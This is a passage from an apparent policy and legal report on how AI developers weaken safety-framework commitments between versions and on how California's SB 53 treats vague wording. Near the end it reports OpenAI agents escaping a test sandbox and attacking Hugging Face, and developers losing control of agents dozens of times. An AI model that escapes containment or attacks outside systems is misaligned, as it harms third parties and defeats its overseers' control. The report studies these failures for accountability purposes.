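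The more useful agreement between the projects is that the frameworks lack numerical thresholds. The panel tells Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and tells OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Stelling and colleagues found the same shortage in 2025, when eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds. Readers can check this by looking for the numbers in a framework, without accepting either project's scoring weights.

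## Whether commitments weaken from one version to the next

Rating a framework once doesn't show whether its developer later loosens its commitments. That requires comparing successive versions sentence by sentence, which Zhu did for twelve revisions. Zhu also checked whether readers could have learned what changed from each developer's own account of the revision. The study is a single-author preprint, first posted on 9 September 2026 and corrected on 3 November. The figures below come from the corrected version unless stated otherwise.

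### How Zhu traces a commitment

The comparison covers seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection, because the other five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had published only one numbered or dated version. It uses twelve pairs of consecutive versions, four of them from xAI, and contains 710 commitment instances.

For each pair of versions, the coder takes each commitment in the older text and looks for the passage in the newer text that governs the same subject, even if its number, place or wording has changed. The coder then records whether the developer retained, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Finally, the coder looks for commitments that appear only in the newer text and records them as additions.

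A change counts only if it is material, meaning that it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong its verb is on the obligation ladder, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Of the 710 instances, 480 changed materially, including 174 additions.

A language model did the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction.

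Matching a commitment to its counterpart in the next version can take judgement. In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The 2025 version has no such sentence, so Zhu first recorded a removal. On re-examination, Zhu reclassified it as a weakening, because a clause that gives OpenAI discretion over third-party evaluations partly covers the same subject. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change.

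### The silent revision rate

Zhu compares each material change with the developer's published account of the revision, which may be a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy of the text. Comments employees make in a personal capacity do not count. A change is "announced" if someone who read only the account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is "partly announced" if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is "silent".

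The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version, unlike the lenient one, counts partly announced changes as silent. Microsoft, for example, made 21 material changes to its first framework in the 2026 edition. It announced 3, partly announced 5 and did not announce the other 13.

- Strict rate: (5 + 13) ÷ 21 = 0.86
- Lenient rate: 13 ÷ 21 = 0.62

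With so few changes, both rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.65 to 0.95 and from 0.41 to 0.79.

Microsoft only partly announced a change to how often it reviews its framework. It had promised an explicit discussion of possible improvements every six months, and now promises one "at least every twelve months". SB 53 and the Code of Practice require a review at least once a year, so neither required Microsoft to halve the frequency. The changelog describes the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader would learn that the schedule had changed but might well assume that the law had demanded more frequent reviews.

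### How often revisions weaken a commitment

Zhu found an account for eight of the twelve revisions. They contain 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict measure (95% interval 59 to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one (26 to 35%, calculated by applying Zhu's formula to the published counts). The table shows how much the revisions differ. Its third column leaves out additions, because a new commitment has no earlier version to weaken. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

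| Revision | Date of newer text | Existing commitments materially changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 57 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 32 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 23 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 edition | February 2026 | 13 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
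| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 60 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 24 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 16 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 edition to 2.0 | July 2026 | 15 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | February 2025 to June 2026 | 66 | 65% | No account | No account |

Across all twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments they materially changed, or 75% (70 to 80%). Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230, but the share is still 67% without them. Axios reports that the AI Safety Index's review panel accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

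The 75% figure depends on how changes are counted. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened even if the change also made it stronger in another respect. Without these mixed changes, the share falls to 70%. Leaving out the 174 new commitments has a larger effect. If they are included, the 230 cases make up 48% of all material changes. Meta, for instance, added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision and weakened 11.

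When developers alter an existing commitment, they usually loosen it, but this doesn't establish that the frameworks became weaker overall. Counting changes couldn't settle that question anyway, because a promise to pause training counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting. Some revisions also strengthen commitments. Google DeepMind strengthened most of the commitments it changed in version 3.1, seven months after a revision that had mostly weakened them.

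### How developers describe what they loosened

Developers announced weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. The table below gives the full breakdown, calculated from Zhu's counts for the eight revisions with an account of the changes.

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
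| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings (p = 0.022). On the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.74). Developers failed to mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but when they weakened a commitment, they were more likely to mention the subject without saying which way it had changed. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it removed the numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

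The p-value overstates the evidence for even the strict result, because the test treats every change as independent, and the same people presumably wrote most of the entries in a given changelog. If each revision counts as one observation, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Some of the seven differences are also tiny. In Anthropic's version 3.0, 77% of weakenings and 75% of strengthenings were silent, and there were only four strengthenings.

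In the September version, Zhu considered two explanations from the sociology of organisations for what changelogs leave out. The first is that people who write a changelog may describe a revision as they understood it from inside, and so leave gaps unintentionally. That would explain why changelogs omit changes in general, but not why they leave out weakenings more often. The second is that an organisation that wants to look responsible may talk more about what it adds than about what it loosens. Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

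In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying whenever its ability to build larger models outstripped its safety procedures. The October 2024 version softened this promise. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. It was harder for outsiders to notice than Anthropic's announcement in February 2026 that it was dropping the promise, which the press covered within a day. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported both the decision and the company's reasons.

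Longer explanations did not always mean fewer silent changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long, but 67% of the changes counted as silent under the strict measure. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 is 358 words long and had the lowest strict rate, 48%. Zhu argues that itemising matters more than length, since accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates. But the correlation (-0.58) comes from only eight revisions, too few to rule out chance, and it shrinks to -0.13 after adjusting for the number of changes each account had to cover.

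A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, is more dependable than a changelog. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. In a separate test, Zhu traced the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all of which appeared in the redline. Someone who read only the changelog and the version history would have missed one change and learned of another without learning whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. A redline does not label a change as a weakening, but a reader can work that out by comparing the old and new wording.

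Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments, in a form that readers can check against the text. SB 53 requires developers only to justify such changes.

### Examples of weaker wording

The table shows several ways to weaken a commitment. Zhu does not name the developer behind the first two examples, but Stelling and colleagues attributed the newer wording in both to version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

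| Developer | Older wording | Newer wording | Developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Status not given |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Status not given |
| Meta | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Announced |
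| OpenAI | No exemption for models derived from a less capable one | Such models ordinarily need no additional safety measures | Silent |
| xAI | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark | Unquantified "acceptance criteria" with "a margin of security" | None published |

Google DeepMind kept the duty but replaced the names of its councils with "appropriate governance function", which made it harder to establish who had failed to perform the duty. An investigator could find out that a named council never met, but the new phrase could refer to almost any group of employees.

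Meta's change may be one of the milder ones, although it sounds the most dramatic. The older text already required Meta to reduce a high-risk model's danger to moderate levels, and the newer text still bars external deployment unless Meta has strong additional evidence that its mitigations achieve this. Zhu coded the change as mixed, and Meta discloses it plainly in its changelog.

xAI's revision of June 2026 is the most relevant to SB 53, because the December 2025 text that it replaced says it complies with the Act. Zhu found that xAI had materially changed 34 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 71% of them. In the older text, xAI had written that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Instead, it replaced the one for honesty with criteria that contain no number.

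xAI may have had a good reason. The honesty test had little to do with catastrophe, according to its critics, and a developer should be able to drop a poor measure. But Zhu searched for a changelog, announcement or other account of the revision and found none, so the public does not know whether this was xAI's reason. The absence may also matter legally, since SB 53 requires a published justification for a material modification.

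Zhu found no account of the changes in xAI's three earlier revisions either. The silent revision rate can't be calculated without one, so the headline figures exclude xAI, the developer that explained the least. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the strict rate from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%.

Developers can also change a text without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta made two material changes to version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025. One deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered, so that it referred only to models that exceed existing frontier capabilities.

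### How reliable the coding is

The September version of the study gave a strict rate of 67% and a lenient rate of 53%. Zhu then had the language model repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 rows where at least one repeat gave a different result. About 80 changes were reclassified from "silent" to "partly announced". The lenient rate fell to 30%, but the strict rate hardly changed because it treats the two categories alike.

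Zhu had also reported tentative evidence that developers who described a revision in prose left a larger share of changes unmentioned than those who listed them. The corrected rates are 70% for prose and 61% for lists, and Zhu now says the difference is not established (p = 0.13).

One Anthropic commitment shows how much the coding depends on judgement. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances if Anthropic could not secure them, which version 3.0 omits. In September, Zhu listed this among the changes that Anthropic's account did not identify. In November, Zhu coded it as announced, because Anthropic had said it was replacing its unilateral commitments with more realistic ones. Both readings are reasonable, since Anthropic disclosed the general retreat but readers could not have learned from that passage that the deletion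 promise was gone.

Apart from Zhu, the only coders were two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which each independently coded a sample of fifty rows. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The models agreed closely with Zhu's final codes on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on what kind of change it was (0.92 for both). They agreed less on whether the developer had announced the change (0.59 and 0.60). By a common convention, an alpha below about 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

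The evidence that developers loosen commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact silent revision rates. Agreement between language models does not fully replace a human coder, because the models may make the same mistakes. Anthropic also makes both models, and its policies account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silent revision rates. There is no sign that this biased the coding in Anthropic's favour, but using a human coder would remove the doubt. Zhu both designed the rules and judged the disputed cases, though the main correction went against the study's original argument.

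The results also depend on how changes are grouped. If all the changes in one section of a framework count as a single change, and the section counts as announced when any of them was announced, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. These lower rates are more useful to someone who wants to know which parts of a document changed, while the higher rates are more useful to someone relying on a particular promise.

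The main limit of Zhu's study for judging what California can enforce is that most of the documents it covers are voluntary policies. Zhu's collection includes the compliance frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the study does not trace changes within them because OpenAI had published only one version and Anthropic's first three were no longer available. Zhu used Anthropic's current framework mainly to check whether commitments missing from the company's voluntary policy had moved there. Zhu did not use OpenAI's framework in this way because it appeared thirteen months after the policy revision Zhu studied.

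This also makes it hard to judge whether SB 53 has improved matters. The strict silent rate was 60% for revisions completed before the Act took effect and 67% for those completed afterwards. The comparison covers only eight revisions, and the Act's duty to justify changes probably does not apply to most of the later ones.

### What the Watchtower records

The Midas Project's Watchtower, an online dashboard, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. It is a collection of individual cases, so it cannot show how common a problem is. But it can record when a company reads an unchanged commitment more loosely, which a comparison of texts would miss.

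Gallagher sorts the cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is an example of changing a rule. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, despite the model's score on the company's honesty test, is an example of ignoring one. Gallagher also notes that xAI's first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. Some of the changes that Zhu traced from that draft may therefore show xAI finishing a document rather than retreating from a settled policy.

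According to Gallagher, the clearest case of evasion is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher says this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but much later in the report it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

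OpenAI defended itself by calling the wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model could also operate autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the language was not ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

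If the critics are right, OpenAI weakened the commitment without changing its wording. If OpenAI adds the autonomy condition to its next Preparedness Framework, readers comparing the versions would see the weakening only then, months after the company first acted on the condition.

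## Whether California penalises vague wording

SB 53 does not penalise vague wording in itself. California can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, for misleading people about its risks, or for publishing a framework that falls short of what the Act requires. Only the last gives a developer much legal reason to write precisely, and no court appears to have decided how precise a framework must be.

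### The grounds for a penalty

The penalty provision is short. Under California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that the Act requires;
- makes a statement that the Act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
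- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

A developer can't avoid reporting incidents by wording its framework vaguely, because the Act itself defines the incidents and sets the deadlines. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The other three grounds for a penalty all depend in some way on what the developer wrote.

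The framework is one of the documents that a developer must publish or transmit. Others are the transparency report for each new model and a summary of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, which goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Because the provision requires a "compliant" document, a developer can't satisfy it by posting just any page under the right title, and the Attorney General can argue that a published framework leaves out something the Act requires.

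Subdivision (e) of section 22757.12 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone does not excuse an unreasonable claim.

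This exception covers only statements. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework through an honest mistake has still failed to comply, although a court might treat the lapse as less severe and set a lower penalty.

The ban on misleading statements also covers statements outside the compliance framework, such as those in a voluntary safety policy, a blog post or a report on a model. If OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that a safeguard was in place when it wasn't, the Attorney General could sue over that statement. But a company that sincerely promised something in a voluntary policy and later changed its mind would probably not have made a false statement, and the Act would not require it to keep the promise.

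Some published summaries of the penalties are incomplete. National Law Review's list leaves out a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, the ground for penalties that makes the choice of verb so important. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill includes that ground but omits failure to report incidents.

### One promise in two versions

Suppose a developer's framework covers everything the Act requires, and one sentence concerns safety test X. That sentence could be firm ("We will run test X before deployment") or loose ("We may run test X where appropriate"). In either case, the developer then releases a model without running the test.

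| Ground for a penalty | "We will run test X before deployment" | "We may run test X where appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to comply with the framework | Violation | No violation |
| Making a misleading statement | Only if the developer never meant to run the test, or later claims that it kept its promise | Only if the developer had already ruled the test out, or later claims that it ran it |
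| Failing to publish a compliant document | No violation | Probably no violation, if the rest of the framework explains how the developer assesses risk |

To prove that the developer broke the firm promise, the Attorney General would only have to show that it released the model without running the test. Under the loose version, the developer could argue that the test wasn't appropriate for this model and that, even if it was, "may" left the choice to the developer. Changing "may" to "will" would remove only the second defence. The Attorney General would still have to prove that the test was appropriate, probably from the developer's own records of what it thought at the time.

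Misleading statements are harder to judge. "We will run test X" is about the future, so skipping the test does not by itself show that the statement was false when the developer wrote it. The Attorney General would need evidence that the developer never intended to run the test.

The developer's later statements could be easier to attack. Suppose it skips a test and announces at release, "We followed our framework." That statement is false if the framework firmly promised the test. A developer whose promise was loosely worded can make the same claim without risk, because it is true. The good-faith exception might protect the developer that made the firm promise, but only if the person who approved the announcement reasonably believed that the test had taken place.

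The loose version, "we may run test X", could still be misleading. Most readers would take it to mean that the developer was at least open to running the test. If its managers had already abandoned the test, the sentence would be literally true but give the wrong impression. Evidence of this would probably come from internal messages or an employee. The Act helps by prohibiting retaliation against certain employees who take information to the Attorney General, and by letting those employees sue if a company retaliates.

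Outsiders also have some chance of noticing a missing test, because the transparency report must summarise the results of the developer's risk assessments. A reader who knew about test X could see that the report had no result for it. Under the loose version, that would show only that the developer had used its discretion.

### The incentive to write loosely

In this example, only the developer that told the public more about its plans clearly broke the law, though its conduct was no worse than the other's. A company that expects to break some of its promises therefore has good reason to make fewer of them, or to word them so that it can't break them.

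The size of the penalty limits this incentive. The Act applies to companies with revenues above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue. The penalty section does not explain how to count violations, so skipping one test for three models might be one violation or three. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a report on the first public allegation under the Act, Nolan (2026) writes that penalties could run into the millions, depending on how severe the noncompliance is and how long it lasts. That would still be a small expense for a leading developer, whose lawyers would probably worry more about a public finding that it had broken a safety law, and about how others might use that finding in court.

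A small penalty also gives a developer little reason to keep an expensive promise. If the test would delay a valuable release by a month, the developer might prefer to pay the penalty. The low cap therefore reduces both the benefit of hedging and the cost of breaking a promise.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise in its framework by amending the framework first. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the Act's minimum is low: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and change it as needed. A developer could write that it "will" run a test, then change "will" to "may" before releasing a model without running it. Firm wording is therefore less risky for a company that checks its framework before each release.

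The ban on misleading statements does little to offset the incentive to be vague. It discourages companies from overstating what they do, but they can comply by claiming less. "We conduct rigorous testing" is also much harder to prove false than "we ran test X on 4 March", so a well-advised company might respond to the ban by removing the test's name and date.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have depended less on what developers wrote. It would have barred them from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. "Unreasonable" is also vague, but a court would have decided what it meant. Under SB 53, the developer chooses the words and gets the first chance to interpret them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, according to the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis of SB 53. He agreed that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable",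 but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature observes that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But the findings only explain the Act's purpose. The Attorney General could not seek a penalty under SB 53 from a company simply for being careless.

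### Whether a vague framework "describes" an approach

The strongest argument that California already penalises some vagueness rests on the verb "describes". A framework must describe how the developer approaches each of the ten required subjects, so one that doesn't is arguably not "compliant". But this argument is much stronger against uninformative wording than against wording that informs the reader without committing the developer to anything. The invented examples below, on the use of outside assessors, show the difference.

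| What the framework contains | Does it describe the developer's approach? |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | No |
| "We manage our use of third parties appropriately." | Probably not, because it only restates the subject |
| "We decide case by case whether to consult outside assessors." | Probably |
| "We obtain two outside assessments before every release." | Yes |

The third sentence could be a complete and accurate description of what the company does. The public learns from it that the company has no fixed rule, which is useful to know. The Attorney General could object that it omits what the company considers in each case, but if the company has no settled criteria, there may be nothing more to describe. A duty to describe its approach can require a company to disclose that it has kept this discretion, but can't require it to adopt a fixed rule.

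Thresholds are a more promising target for enforcement. The Act requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If a developer writes only that risks must be "acceptable", readers cannot tell how it defines those thresholds. xAI's framework of June 2026 is close to this, since it omits the earlier numbers and has no risk tiers. If xAI relies on that text in California, the Attorney General could plausibly argue that it is incomplete. xAI could reply that the Act lets it choose its approach, and that an overall judgement based on all the evidence is an approach. That reply seems weaker for thresholds than for outside assessors, because a company that refers to a threshold ought to be able to say what it is.

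The purpose of the Act also supports a more demanding reading. The legislature said it intended "to create more transparency". In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers can act too early on poor evidence or wait until serious harm has occurred. In their account, the Act is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A framework so generic that it could belong to any company provides almost no such evidence.

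A developer would have serious counterarguments. The Act sets no level of detail, as the Assembly committee acknowledged, and courts are reluctant to penalise someone under a rule that gave no fair warning of what it required. A company could reasonably argue that it had no way to know one paragraph on thresholds was too short. This defence would be much less persuasive for a company that had skipped a subject entirely, because the list of subjects is clear.

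The legislature removed one check on empty wording before passing the bill. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), dated 26 August, outlines the bill about a month before it became law, and some of the provisions it describes were later changed or dropped.

| Subject | Bill in August 2025 | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
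| Independent audits | A section requiring them | None |
| Incident reports | Through a mechanism set up by the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Section 22757.15 | Attorney General's authority to update the rules | Civil penalties |
| False statements | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and it became law on 29 September.

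The loss of the audits probably matters most for vague wording. An auditor hired by the company to check its conduct against its own framework would soon find out which clauses were impossible to apply, and would tell the company long before an official sued. Without audits, a vague clause can stay in a framework for years and no one outside the company has to decide what it means.

The legislature evidently expected the Attorney General to judge the content of frameworks to some extent, because it kept the duty to describe and the word "compliant" when it removed the audits. A developer might argue that removing the audits shows the legislature didn't want outsiders to judge content, but that reads too much into the change. Audits are expensive, and the bill's opponents could have objected to the cost alone.

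More than a year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, which companies the rules should cover, and how officials should sort information about incidents. They expect these early choices to shape how California manages AI risks "for years to come". This implies that the Act itself does not settle how detailed a framework must be.

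California could press for more detail without new legislation. The Attorney General could publish guidance explaining, for example, that a framework should state for each subject who makes the decision, what evidence they use and what happens as a result. The guidance would not bind a court, but it would make it much harder for a company to claim that it had no warning. The Carnegie report may have some influence on the state, because one of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, so that developer also has access to the reasoning behind the report.

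### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known dispute over wording under SB 53 began about six weeks after the Act took effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring those safeguards for any model with High capability in cybersecurity. Nolan's report does not mention a formal complaint to the state, and the group itself could not have sued for the penalty.

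OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It said it had included this explanation in the model's safety report to clarify the framework, and told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he had read the relevant documents and did not find the criteria ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This objection holds even if OpenAI is accurately describing what it originally meant, because an explanation published with the model is too late to warn anyone.

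The timing could also matter legally. If the framework already contained the autonomy condition, OpenAI changed nothing and complied. If it didn't, the explanation in the safety report narrowed an existing duty, and OpenAI would have needed to amend the framework and publish a justification. If such a change didn't count as an amendment, a company could avoid the rules on amendments by calling every change a clarification.

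OpenAI's reading depends on a second uncertain judgement, that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. The company had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

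OpenAI seems to have handled uncertainty differently for the two abilities. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI writes that it had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of a clear demonstration as enough to leave the safeguards off. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, the model might have needed the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as better tests for autonomy than for cyber capability, but OpenAI's admission that it lacks a definitive test for autonomy weakens that explanation.

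One of at least two approaches open to the Attorney General was to claim that OpenAI had failed to comply. The Attorney General would first have had to establish which document was binding in February, because OpenAI did not publish its compliance framework until 28 May. Nolan treats the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, and in the reply she reports, OpenAI disputes what the text means, not whether it applies. If OpenAI had argued that the Preparedness Framework was not its framework under the Act, it would have had to point to another document that was.

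The other possible claim concerns the safety report's statement that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". The safeguards the report then describes are meant to obstruct "threat actors", meaning people who misuse the model, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had activated everything the High classification required. However, the report later discusses the missing misalignment safeguards, which makes it harder to argue that the statement was misleading overall and easier for OpenAI to claim good faith.

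If a framework's wording is truly ambiguous, it is unclear whether a court would favour the state or the developer. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have prevented the problem, and the same reasoning would favour the state here. But a framework is not a contract, and SB 53 imposes a penalty, so a court might give the developer the benefit of the doubt instead. Ambiguity would then be nearly as useful to a developer as an explicit exception, because the developer could decide what a sentence meant after learning what its model could do.

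Nolan wrote that the case might become the first test of the Act. The Attorney General's office told her it was committed to enforcing California's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty is known to have followed.

### The Attorney General's actions so far

California's largest case against a frontier developer concerns a different event and relies on older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena around the start of October as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance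 with California law.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his view that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK) describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

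Neither is a claim for the penalty in SB 53 itself. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the amount available under the Unfair Competition Law. It would take 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The difference may matter less than it seems, because courts can count many separate violations in a case about misleading statements. The state also wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

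The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to help prove a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a business practice is "unlawful" under that law if it violates another statute.

The wording of OpenAI's assurances matters to part of the case. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It cites assurances of "robust monitoring" and of tests under strict control with "constant oversight". Companies often argue that general praise for their own products is too vague to mislead anyone, and OpenAI could make that argument about "robust monitoring", since people can disagree about what counts as robust. The claim of constant oversight is easier to disprove, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack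 only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The same problem would arise if the state tried to enforce OpenAI's compliance framework, which was published several weeks before the attack and lists sandboxing models as a security control. OpenAI did use a sandbox, but the agents got out. To show that OpenAI violated the framework, the state would have to establish either that the framework promised a sandbox of a certain strength or that one with such serious flaws didn't count as a sandbox.

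The nuisance claim avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on any promise. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A company cannot rebut that argument by pointing to a "may" in its framework. But a nuisance case is slow and expensive, and the state brought this one only after an attack. SB 53 was supposed to let officials act on a broken promise before anyone was harmed.

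OpenAI rejects the state's account. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He adds that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. IBTimes UK notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

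The investigation also shows that the evidence needed to apply vague standards can be hard to get. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI did tell the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that resisted handing over its internal risk assessments could similarly delay a case about whether a risk was "acceptable".

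Private groups have also begun to sue. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Public Citizen and three other organisations sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They argue that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm, and ask for court orders, not penalties.

SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue a developer for breaking its framework. However, plaintiffs can sometimes use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge a breach of a statute they could not enforce directly, if they have lost money or property and the legislature has not ruled out such suits. Section 22757.15 lets only the Attorney General seek the civil penalty, but it does not mention court orders. A private group could therefore argue that a court may order a developer to keep the promises in its framework. If courts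 agreed, many more parties could sue to enforce frameworks, and developers' lawyers would have an even stronger reason to replace "will" with "may".

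## Whether the European Union, New York and Illinois treat vagueness differently

None of the three regimes penalises a developer for vague wording alone, but each does more than California to make developers explain what their frameworks mean. In the European Union, a regulator can demand answers and fine a company for incomplete ones. New York requires more detail, and Illinois will require developers to open their records to an outside auditor every year.

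### From a vague framework to a European fine

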